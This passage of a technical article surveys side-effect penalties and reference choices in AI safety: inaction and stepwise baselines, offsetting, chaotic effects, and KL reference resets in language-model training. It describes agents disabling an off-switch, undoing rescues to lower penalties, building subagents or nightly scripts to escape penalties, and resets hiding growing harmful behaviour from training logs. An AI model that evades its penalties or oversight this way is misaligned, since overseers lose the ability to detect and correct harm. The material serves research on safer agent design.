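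Relative reachability counts only lost options, while attainable utility preservation counts any change in the agent's abilities, including gains. Turner and colleagues tested this difference with an off-switch that would end the episode unless the agent disabled it. Planning agents that were penalised only for losses disabled the switch. They incurred no penalty for doing so because staying on let them achieve more than in the reference, in which they were off. An agent penalised for both gains and losses relative to the inaction baseline left the switch alone.

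### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this isn't true of every agent. If an agent takes over a car already travelling along a motorway and then does nothing, the car will probably crash. The penalty then measures how far the world is from a reference state in which the car has crashed.

Suppose there are 100 states of interest, each counted as 1 if it is reachable and 0 if not. Five are reachable from the wreck, 70 after hitting another car and driving on, and 90 after driving on safely. Suppose also that each larger set contains the smaller ones.

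| Outcome | States still reachable | Score if only losses count | Score if any change counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on safely | 90 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Hits another car and drives on | 70 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Leaves the road | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent driving a car causes a collision, but the car would have been wrecked if the agent had done nothing. A penalty that counts only lost options would be zero, because the damaged car still has more options than the wreck. A penalty that counts any change would get smaller as the agent did more damage, because the car would end up closer to the wrecked state. Krakovna and colleagues describe a milder case. At any point on a winding road, a car would crash if the agent stopped acting, so a penalty that compares each step with inaction wouldn't apply to spilling coffee in the car.

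Designers could use a better default, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that writing a known safe policy takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible. Armstrong and Levinstein's definition may do better on the motorway, because the human driver might still have been at the wheel if nobody had ever turned the AI on. That reference is harder to compute, since designers would have to model the driver instead of an agent that repeatedly takes a "do nothing" action.

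### Harm that would have happened anyway

Even when inaction causes no harm itself, the world may get worse without the agent's help. Suppose a failing disk will destroy a hospital's only copy of its patient records at midnight. An agent that notices the fault and tells nobody has a deviation score of zero. If it deletes the records itself at eleven, the score rises for an hour and returns to zero at midnight, when the records would have been lost anyway. If it instead copies the records to a working disk, and the penalty counts any change, its score stays above zero for as long as the records survive.

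Armstrong and Levinstein describe a low-impact AI that could aim a laser at an approaching asteroid but would refuse to, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. They suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one of the laser's two coordinates. Designers penalise each AI only for its impact in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying one has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

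Krakovna defends the inaction baseline on the grounds that it describes what happens by default, not what should happen. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that the baseline is meant to filter out bad outcomes the agent didn't cause. Without that filter, an agent has a reason to interfere with other people. In one of the 2018 tests, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the reference was the starting state, in which nobody had eaten the sushi, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. With the inaction baseline, they left it alone because the customer would have eaten it in the reference world too.

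The 2020 paper turns this into a formal condition: if the agent has no task reward, doing nothing must be optimal. The proposed method rewards the agent for being able to carry out possible future tasks, but only those that it could also have carried out after doing nothing. If reaching a goal would take $n$ steps from the actual state and $n'$ steps from the reference state, the agent's credit is

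$$\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$$

Once the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference world, $n'$ is infinite for any task that needs the sushi, so the credit is zero whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method meets their condition when events are deterministic. Chance makes the comparison harder. If the customer has a 10 percent chance of walking in, the agent should leave the sushi alone whether or not he comes, but averaging over both possibilities doesn't determine which world to compare with.

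The same filter removes the patient records from the calculation. After midnight, no task that needs them is possible in the reference world, so the agent gains nothing from having saved them. The defence correctly describes what the agent caused, and designers have good reason not to want an agent that prevents every loss it can foresee. But it doesn't show that an outcome with a low score is acceptable. It also helps little in the motorway case, where the designers put the agent in control specifically to prevent the default. Krakovna told AXRP that this research could do harm by creating a false sense of security, if an impact measure that seemed effective led designers to leave out other safeguards.

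### Offsetting

An agent can also lower its penalty by undoing what it has done, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward of 1 for lifting it off, and loses 0.5 for each step on which the world differs from the reference, where the vase breaks. Five steps remain after the agent lifts the vase. For simplicity, assume that the difference disappears as soon as the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

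| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift it off and keep it safe | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Lift it off and put it back after one step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back, which lets it break. This is true for any penalty $p$ above zero per step, however small, because keeping the vase safe earns $1 - 5p$ and putting it back earns $1 - p$. Comparing only the final state with the reference would give a deviation score of zero, because the vase is broken in both.

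Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour in 2018, in a gridworld where the agent earned 50 points for lifting the vase. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, agents lifted the vase and then put it back. In the reference world the vase was already broken, whereas an agent that had rescued it would need a few steps to break it. Rescuing the vase therefore made states with a broken vase slightly less reachable, which incurred a penalty. Without the discount, those states counted as fully reachable, so the penalty disappeared and the agent left the vase safe. Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility preservation with the inaction baseline also led the agent to put the vase back.

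Designers sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, or the wind may knock something over. The inaction baseline encourages this because the door stays closed in the reference world. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the cases by each effect's role in the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo it, but keeping the vase intact is the goal of the rescue, so the agent should not undo that.

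Offsetting can also conceal a dangerous act. Suppose an agent saves electricity by turning off a hospital ward's alarms for ten minutes, then turns them back on. If no patient needed help in that time, the ward ends up as it would have been without the agent. The penalty covers the ten minutes when the alarms were off, and a check of the final state would not show that the patients had been at risk.

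In the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Krakovna, who posts as Vika, argues that the task reward should prevent the bad kind of offsetting. Designers could reward the agent for every step the vase is off the belt, instead of only once for rescuing it. In the example above, keeping the vase off the belt would then earn 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, while putting it back after one step would still earn 0.5.

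Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution:

- A reward high enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be high enough to outweigh the penalty for real damage that accompanies the work.
- Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

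They propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This requires a reliable graph and a task with a definite goal. Even then, some consequences of success are unwelcome. Krakovna and her interviewer, Daniel Filan, discussed an agent that builds a nuclear power plant. The designers want the electricity and everything people go on to do with it, but they want the agent to clean up the pollution, even though the electricity and the pollution both result from completing the task. Krakovna said she had no good answer to this.

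### Chaotic surroundings

In the cases above, the penalty was too small or fell on the wrong behaviour. The penalty can also be so large for every action that it no longer distinguishes between them. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The world now differs greatly from the reference, yet nobody would call serving apricots a high-impact action.

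Weather is chaotic in the same way, so almost anything an agent does will eventually change it. Suppose a penalty counts how many of 1,001 variables differ from the reference. A thousand describe the weather, and one records whether the agent has injured someone. After a few weeks, any action will have changed 500 of the weather variables, so a careful agent scores 500 and one that injures a person scores 501. If completing the task earns a reward of 1, the penalty's weight λ must be below 0.002 or the agent will do nothing. With λ that low, an injury adds less than 0.002 to the penalty, so the agent would injure someone to take a shortcut worth 0.2 percent of the task's reward. A designer who used the score as an alarm would have to set the threshold above 500 to allow any work, and natural variation of a few points would then hide the injury.

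Arbital's *Safe impact measure* states two conflicting requirements. The measure must capture every change that people might care about, and it must not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact.

Designers often look for λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may be unsafe, because a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might take the agent straight from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. Krakovna said that a range of values worked in the box gridworld, but she did not know whether this would hold in more complex environments. In the 2018 experiments, she and her colleagues tried eight values for each penalty. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they chose the best value using a measure of true performance that real designers would not have.

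One remedy is to describe the world in less detail. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because chaos also affects large-scale features such as the weather, and because an advanced system may need to develop its own, more detailed descriptions to predict the effects of its actions.

Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities instead of two specific histories, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days, and the agent's action scrambles next month's weather without making rain more or less likely. If we compare the actual history with a single reference history, we should expect rain in only one of them on 42 percent of days (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The difference is zero if we compare the probabilities of rain. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

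The result of comparing probabilities depends on what the agent can predict. An agent that knew the apricots would decide the election could use them to choose the winner, and the probabilities it calculated would show a large impact. If designers exempted chaotic effects from the penalty, such an agent would have a reason to pursue its goals through them. Krakovna told AXRP that both penalising and ignoring these effects create bad incentives, and that researchers have no good definition of which effects count as chaotic.

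### Whether a distance measure needs a notion of value

Lindner and colleagues argue that the chaos problem is partly a problem about values. People rarely mind if an agent's movements alter the weather, but they would mind if the agent caused a hurricane. Both are deviations from the reference, and distinguishing them requires a criterion other than size.

Their main example is an AI that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for production and loses reward for each kilogram of waste it releases, compared with a reference in which the plant is idle. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points an hour, but one releases 100 kilograms of oxygen and the other 20 kilograms of a poison. With a penalty λ of 0.05 points per kilogram, the oxygen reaction earns 5 points after the penalty and the poisonous one earns 9. The agent chooses the poisonous reaction for any λ between 0 and 0.5, and shuts the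 plant above 0.5. No value of λ makes it prefer the harmless reaction, because the penalty measures mass and the harm depends on toxicity. A penalty that ignores whether effects are good or bad also discourages unexpected benefits, such as a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

The designers could make each kilogram of poison count a hundred times as much, but someone would have to know it was poisonous. Attainable utility preservation lets designers use this kind of knowledge by choosing auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about. Lindner and colleagues reply that specifying those rewards well enough for every situation brings back the original problem that designers can't write down everything they want.

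Krakovna largely agrees. She told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. She thinks values can enter through the description of the world or through the weights on different options. The description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences that people care about. It would distinguish a green vase from a red one if people had a preference, but ignore the positions of individual molecules. She also suggested that even if designers must learn human preferences to build an impact penalty, keeping it separate might make the resulting reward function easier for people to interpret.

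In the comments on Vika Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that an impact measure needs information about meaning, because killing a pedestrian is bad and startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna replied that measures based on options already separate these cases, since a death removes far more options. Koen Holtman then asked about a vehicle that must run over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He doubted that anyone could reproduce human judgements about such choices by adjusting how much each loss of options counts. Krakovna accepted that impact measures probably need information about meaning, but thought an agent might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

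Alexander Turner, the lead researcher on *Conservative Agency*, replied that the answer depends on what the penalty is for. He was most concerned with stopping a very capable agent from gaining power, and he expected that a clean solution to that problem, if one exists, would work without information about meaning. But attainable utility preservation can miss ordinary side effects. If an agent's actions break a vase on the other side of the planet, the agent's own ability to achieve its goals hardly changes, so the penalty would not register the loss. The success with five random reward functions is weaker evidence than it first appears, because almost any damage in a small gridworld gets in the agent's way.

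*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation from auxiliary rewards to arbitrary scoring functions. It adjusts λ while the system is running and gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which removes the need to guess a safe λ in advance. But someone still has to define which outcomes are undesirable. If the plant's operators counted only the mass of its waste, the guarantees would not cover the poison.

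## References that are updated as the system acts

With the inaction baseline, an agent is penalized for a change on every step until the change is gone, so it may put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Designers can remove this incentive by updating the reference at each step, so that they compare each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Developers of language models do something similar when they replace the reference policy partway through training. In both cases, whatever the system has already done, including any harm, becomes part of the reference.

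### The stepwise inaction baseline

Let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows $s$ when the agent takes action $a$, and let ∅ again stand for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual state with the state that one step of inaction would have produced:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s'_t = f(s_{t-1}, \varnothing)$$

The agent's penalty is λ times the distance between the two. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the agent receives the penalty for each change only once, on the same step as any reward for that change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later.

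In the earlier vase example, the agent earns 1 point for lifting the vase off the belt and loses 0.5 for each step on which the actual state differs from the reference. Once the vase is off the belt, the new reference also has it off the belt, so the agent loses nothing by leaving it there.

| Plan | Total with the inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
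| Lift it off and keep it safe | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Lift it off and put it back after one step | 0.5 | 0 |

In the gridworld version of this task, the agent kept the vase safe under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with the stepwise baseline. These included the penalties that count any change, all of which had led to offsetting under the inaction baseline. Agents with the stepwise baseline also left the customer's sushi alone.

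### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is in mid-air and still intact. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the latest step, so the reference also contains a broken vase.

Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. One rollout starts from the state after the agent's action and the other from the state after a step of inaction. If the agent drops the vase, it breaks in the first rollout, while in the second the agent is still holding it. Comparing the two penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as it lets go.

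Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted sum over all future steps instead. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ by some measure $x$, such as how easily the agent could reach a particular goal, the rollout value is

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x(s_{t+k})$$

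where $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of inaction. The sum covers every delay, but it gives long delays little weight. A lasting change that begins $n$ steps later counts for $\gamma^n$ of its full size. With γ at 0.99, that is 37 percent after 100 steps and 0.7 percent after 500, so a slow leak that ruins a building next month may add almost nothing to the penalty.

Rollouts also need a model that predicts what would happen without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues gave their gridworld agents a perfect model.

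### The door and the vase

Even a perfect prediction does not solve the problem if the agent could still prevent the harm. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, the agent that goes shopping can save a vase indoors from the wind by closing the front door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout simulates what would happen if it did nothing afterwards. The door stays open and the vase breaks, so the agent receives a penalty for a broken vase. Closing the door later does not reduce this penalty. Once the door is open, the broken vase is also the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

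Suppose that the penalty depends only on the vase, that a difference in its condition adds 1 point, and that the wind would break the vase on the step after the door opens.

| Reference | Leaves the door open | Closes the door, if only losses count | Closes the door, if any change counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Inaction baseline, final state only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

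Rollouts add 1 point of penalty to every plan that involves opening the door. This makes the agent less willing to leave the house, but it doesn't affect what the agent does once the door is open. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent has no reason to close the door, and it would leave the door open if closing it took even slight effort. If the penalty counts any change, closing the door adds another point, because saving the vase departs from the default.

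Vika gives a more dangerous version. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps moving unless the agent brakes. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is now the default outcome, so the agent gets no penalty for driving on and would probably get one for braking.

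Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode. The agent then has a reason to close the door, but it also regains its reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues suggest changing the rollouts instead. They point out that a rollout of inaction treats an agent that jumps as if it would make no attempt to land. A rollout could follow the agent's own policy, so that an agent that planned to close the door would not be penalised for the vase when it opened the door. This works only if the agent keeps to its plan. If it reconsiders once the door is open, there is again no penalty for leaving it open.

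### What the agent leaves running

With the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), a paper about agents that anticipate the effects of their actions on others, counts this as a reason to choose that baseline, and also mentions that it avoids penalising an agent repeatedly for one action. Stuart Armstrong argues in the forum post *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* that the lack of a penalty for doing nothing lets an agent escape the penalty altogether.

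His argument needs only one line of algebra. If the agent's latest action was to do nothing, then

$$a_{t-1} = \varnothing \quad \Rightarrow \quad s_t = f(s_{t-1}, \varnothing) = s'_t \quad \Rightarrow \quad d(s_t, s'_t) = 0$$

This holds for every distance measure that gives zero for identical states, provided events are deterministic. (If chance plays a part, the two states can differ, but the difference then includes random variation that has nothing to do with the agent.)

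Suppose the agent builds a second agent, which Armstrong calls a subagent, and does nothing from then on. The subagent's actions are part of the world, so they affect the actual state and the reference state equally. The penalty is zero on every later step, whatever the subagent does.

A subagent does not have to be intelligent. A maintenance agent could write a script that deletes the oldest patient records every night to free disk space, and then stop acting. Each night, the records disappear from both the actual state and the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing that night.

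The inaction baseline does not collapse in this way, because it is a world in which the agent never built anything. Armstrong adds that if the distance measure covers facts about the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of unrelated variables, it counts changes to them whether the agent or a subagent makes them. A measure of what the agent itself can achieve, such as attainable utility preservation, offers less protection.

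Krakovna replied in the comments that the problem is about delayed effects. Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses all of them, with or without a subagent. With rollouts, the agent is penalised for creating the subagent, because the simulation includes what the subagent will do. In the example under discussion, the penalty depended on the agent's ability to press a red button. It missed the subagent because the auxiliary reward counted only presses by the agent itself, and because the subagent never went to the button. Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary rewards that a subagent would be sure to affect, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before its creation.

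Armstrong answered in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this would require designers to define what a subagent is, which he thinks may be impossible. Krakovna disagreed, saying the designers would only have to identify the starting state.

Armstrong's other objection is harder to dismiss. Even if creating a subagent is penalised, the agent will still do it if everything else useful is penalised more. Suppose a job takes 1,000 actions, each with a penalty of 0.01 points, for a total of 10. If the penalty calculated from the rollout for creating a subagent is 3 points, the agent avoids 7 points by creating one to do the job and then doing nothing itself. Designers who want the job done must set λ low enough that some way of doing it is worth the penalty, and using a subagent may be the way with the smallest penalty. Krakovna accepted that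 the comparison matters, but maintained that the penalty would reflect whatever impact the subagent had in the rollouts.

She also identified a reason why delegating might incur a smaller penalty. On a winding road, an agent with rollouts incurs a penalty for every turn of the wheel, because the car would crash without that turn. If it hands the wheel to a subagent, it incurs a penalty once and then takes no further action. In effect, the agent has switched from the stepwise baseline to an inaction baseline that starts when it creates the subagent.

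Armstrong argues that this switch weakens the restriction. A penalty on the agent's abilities is meant to stop it from becoming able to press the red button. After the switch, the subagent must avoid pressing the button, but it can gain the power to do so. In his example, the subagent can acquire the ability to teleport without the penalty that the agent would incur.

An agent may not need a subagent to avoid the penalty. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong describes a robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalised for any change in its ability to reach a red one. The direct route is 8 squares long but passes close to the red button, while the route that stays further away is 46 squares long. If the robot can temporarily disable its ability to turn towards the red button, it is penalised once for the lost ability and then takes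 the direct route with no further penalty. The robot has no reason to press the red button, so it loses nothing it would have used. The same trick works with the inaction baseline.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati applied a stepwise penalty to language-model agents that fix software and play text-based games.

### Resetting the reference policy

Reference resets give KL penalties a moving reference, as the stepwise baseline does for impact penalties. Developers train a policy under a KL penalty for a while, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. Each reset returns the divergence to zero. According to Ackermann and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 training recipe for reasoning models, introduced resets because the KL penalty eventually grew large enough to overwhelm the reward. ProRL reset the reference whenever the reward stopped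 rising.

The optimum formula shows what resets do to the penalty. Suppose every round uses the same reward and the same β, and training reaches the exact optimum each time. After the first round,

$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and it hides only a factor that is the same for every response. The second round starts from $\pi_1$, so

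$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y) \, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, \exp\!\big(2r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Each further round multiplies by the same exponential once more. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/k}\right)$$

This is the optimum of a single round with β divided by $k$. Five rounds with β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round with β = 0.02.

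Resetting the reference can undo a carefully chosen penalty. With a β of 0.5, the policy gives the harmful one-in-a-million response from the first section only 0.005 percent of the time. Five rounds at 0.5, with a reset between rounds, have the same effect as one round at 0.1, after which the policy gives that response 99.8 percent of the time. With enough rounds, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response, as it would without any penalty.

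### Evidence that resets can help

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can work much better than lowering β, which this equivalence alone would not predict. They trained four small language models to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. They trained a smaller reward model on comparisons labelled by the larger one, and trained the policies using only the smaller model's scores. The table shows how often the larger model preferred a policy's summary to the one supplied with the dataset.

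| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets clearly improved results in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets even outperformed the larger one without them. For Pythia 1B, none of the six β values tested with a fixed reference, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the results with resets, so the fixed penalty was not simply too strong.

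They also tested the equivalence directly by comparing a run at a β of 0.3, with a reset every 200 steps, against a run at 0.06 with no resets. After 1,200 steps the two had earned similar proxy rewards, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. (By then it had completed six rounds, so the exact match would be a β of 0.05, a small difference.)

In a further run, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference and, whenever a reset would have occurred, reduced β instead, first to β/2, then to β/3 and so on. Each stage then had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

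Their explanation is that resets lead training towards flatter optima, where a small change to the model's weights hardly affects the reward. At a sharp optimum, a similarly small change causes a large drop. Sharp optima are suspicious because two nearly identical summaries should be about equally good, so if the reward model scores one far above the other, it has probably made a mistake.

The researchers turn this into a bound. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than $c$, and let $P$ be the probability that two responses from the policy are similar but have proxy rewards more than $K$ apart, where $K$ is larger than $c$. The reward model's average loss when it predicts preferences between the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

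$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(c)\big)^2 P$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If $c$ is 0.5, $K$ is 2 and a tenth of pairs are this uneven, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

Measurements during training fit the explanation. Ackermann and colleagues estimated sharpness by altering the policy's weights in 32 random ways and recording the largest fall in reward. Within each round, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The sharpness fell only after that, along with the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses and the size of the training gradient. The gradient's size might also serve as a warning sign. Resetting the reference at that point places it in a region where the reward model is accurate, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy near it. Lowering β while keeping the old reference does not have this effect.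 Longer rounds gave better results, as the explanation predicts, but rounds of 400 steps required too much computation.

Resets made little difference to DPO, a method that learns directly from preferences without a separate reward model. With resets, win rates fell slightly for the two Pythia models and rose slightly for the two Qwen models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that because DPO has no reward model, there are no sharp peaks in reward scores to avoid.

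The benefit was much less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With GPT-4.1-nano as judge, resets scored 17.4 percent against 16.9 for an ordinary KL penalty on the smallest Qwen model, 27.1 against 27.6 on the middle one, and 49.2 against 52.8 on the largest. In two repeats of the whole procedure on the middle model, resets scored 22.3 percent against 25.1 and 42.4 against 38.5. These runs were short and stopped early, which left less time for resets to help. The runs for the smallest and largest models lasted at most 500 steps, enough for two resets at the usual interval.

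The theory has gaps as well. Its proof assumes that actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, whereas language models choose separate tokens. The theory also requires a way to measure how similar two responses are. Finally, a reward model can be wrong over a broad, flat region, and preferring flat optima could then make reward hacking worse. Ackermann and colleagues raise this possibility but did not observe it.

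The larger concern for hidden deviations is that the experiments measured win rates, which describe the typical summary. If resets also made one response in a thousand harmful, the win rate would change by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### How small divergences add up

Designers have good reasons to move a reference. A KL penalty against the original model grows with every useful change, and after a long run it may block further learning. An inaction baseline that started a year ago describes a world without any of the agent's legitimate work, and the agent may still be penalised for all of it. A moving reference removes both problems, but the latest deviation score no longer measures the total change.

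The loss is especially large with KL divergence. Suppose the rewards of the original policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and β is also 0.1. Each round then moves the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference. After five rounds, the divergences measured in each round add up to 2.5 nats, but the policy is 12.5 nats from the original model. In this example, the divergence from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds, while the sum grows linearly.

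The same effect occurs with a rare harmful action. Suppose an agent deletes patient records once in a million tasks, and deletion has a reward advantage of 0.23 points. If β is 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of deletion by about ten.

| Round | Tasks in which the agent deletes records | KL divergence from the current reference | KL divergence from the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.000014 | 0.000014 |
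| 2 | 0.01% | 0.00014 | 0.00036 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0014 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.55 | 6.2 |

By the sixth round, the agent deletes the records in half its tasks, yet that round's divergence is only 0.55 nats, about the same as for the harmless change of phrasing in the earlier example. The divergences from all six rounds add up to only 0.69 nats. After the reference is next reset, an agent that keeps deleting records at this rate has a deviation score of zero.

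A single round with a β of 0.017 would have the same optimum, but the training log would show a divergence of 6.2. Resets hide the change from anyone who looks only at the current penalty. Developers can avoid this by keeping a copy of the original model and measuring divergence from it, as Ackermann and colleagues did when they plotted true reward against that divergence.

Caps on probability ratios weaken in the same way. If developers let each action become at most ten times as likely in a round and then reset the reference, an action can become 100,000 times as likely over five rounds. However many resets there are, the cap keeps an action ruled out only if its probability starts at exactly zero.

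The stepwise inaction baseline is better for measuring changes the agent makes in small steps. With relative reachability, for example, if nothing in the world changes unless the agent acts, the distance between the first and last states can't exceed the sum of the distances between successive states, so the agent can't avoid the penalty for a large change by dividing it into many small ones. The penalty goes wrong when the world keeps changing by itself, as when wind blows through an open door or a script runs every night.

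### Keeping part of the original reference

Some recent methods use a moving reference and a fixed one together. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), each round aims for a policy of the form

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha} \, \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha} \, \exp\!\big(A(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi_t$ is the current one, and $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better a response is than the average. The number α sets the weight of the original. At α = 0 the method amounts to a reset every round, and at α = 1 it is an ordinary fixed penalty.

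Even a small α puts a limit on the total drift. Suppose, as before, that the reward is fixed and each round reaches its target. The log ratio between the current policy and the original then shrinks by a fraction α each round before the new reward term is added. After $k$ rounds, the policy is the same as the optimum under a single fixed penalty of

$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha\beta}{1 - (1-\alpha)^k}$$

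With α and β both at 0.1, this is 0.024 after five rounds and 0.011 after twenty. It never falls below 0.01. With full resets, it would reach 0.005 after twenty rounds and keep falling towards zero.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) does something similar for diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Its method already uses a moving reference, and it adds a KL penalty for diverging from the initial model to prevent reward hacking as the policy drifts. A strong penalty slows learning, so the method varies the penalty's strength with the reward of each sample.

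Vika's post proposes a compromise for impact penalties, in which designers use the inaction baseline but restart it from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward for its task. Once an agent has been rewarded for lifting the vase off the belt, the vase is already safe in its new reference, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. An agent on its way to the shop isn't rewarded until it arrives. Until then, its reference is the house with the door closed, so it still has a reason to close the door.

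The designers would also need rollouts at each restart, to penalise harm that had been set in motion but had not yet happened. The method also relies on rewards being rare. If the agent earned a small reward for every step towards the shop, the baseline would restart as soon as the agent walked through the door, and the open door would become part of the reference.

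## Activation steering measured from an average activation

A reference can also be an activation, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). Many traits, such as politeness or truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. If developers shift activations in the politeness direction, the model usually writes more politely.

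A steering vector is a direction that developers add to activations, or subtract from them, while the model is running. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe a widely used way to find one, called difference-in-means:

1. Collect a target dataset of texts that show the trait and a reference dataset of texts that don't.
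2. Run the model on both and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations for each dataset, and subtract the reference average from the target average.

If $h$ is an activation and a bar marks an average, the steering vector $v$ and the steered activation $h'$ are

$$v = \bar h_{\text{target}} - \bar h_{\text{ref}}, \qquad h' = h + c\,v$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $c$ suppresses the trait.

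KL and impact penalties influence behaviour indirectly, by making some actions less rewarding. Steering changes the activations directly, without changing the model's weights. It doesn't need a deviation score, but developers can compute one from the same vector $v$ by measuring how far an activation is from a reference activation along $v$. This score corresponds to the general formula from the first section with a weight of zero for every direction except $v$.

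### Mean-centring

The reference matters because activations do not spread evenly around zero. They share a large common offset, which Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, include in a simple model of an activation:

$$h_i = a_i f + b + n_i$$

Here $f$ is the direction of the trait, $a_i$ is its strength in text $i$, $b$ is the offset, and $n_i$ is everything else about the text. If the $n_i$ average out to zero, the mean over a target dataset is $\bar a f + b$. The offset is large and unrelated to the trait, so the mean makes a poor steering vector. Mean-centring subtracts the average activation over ordinary training text, which is approximately $b$, and leaves $\bar a f$.

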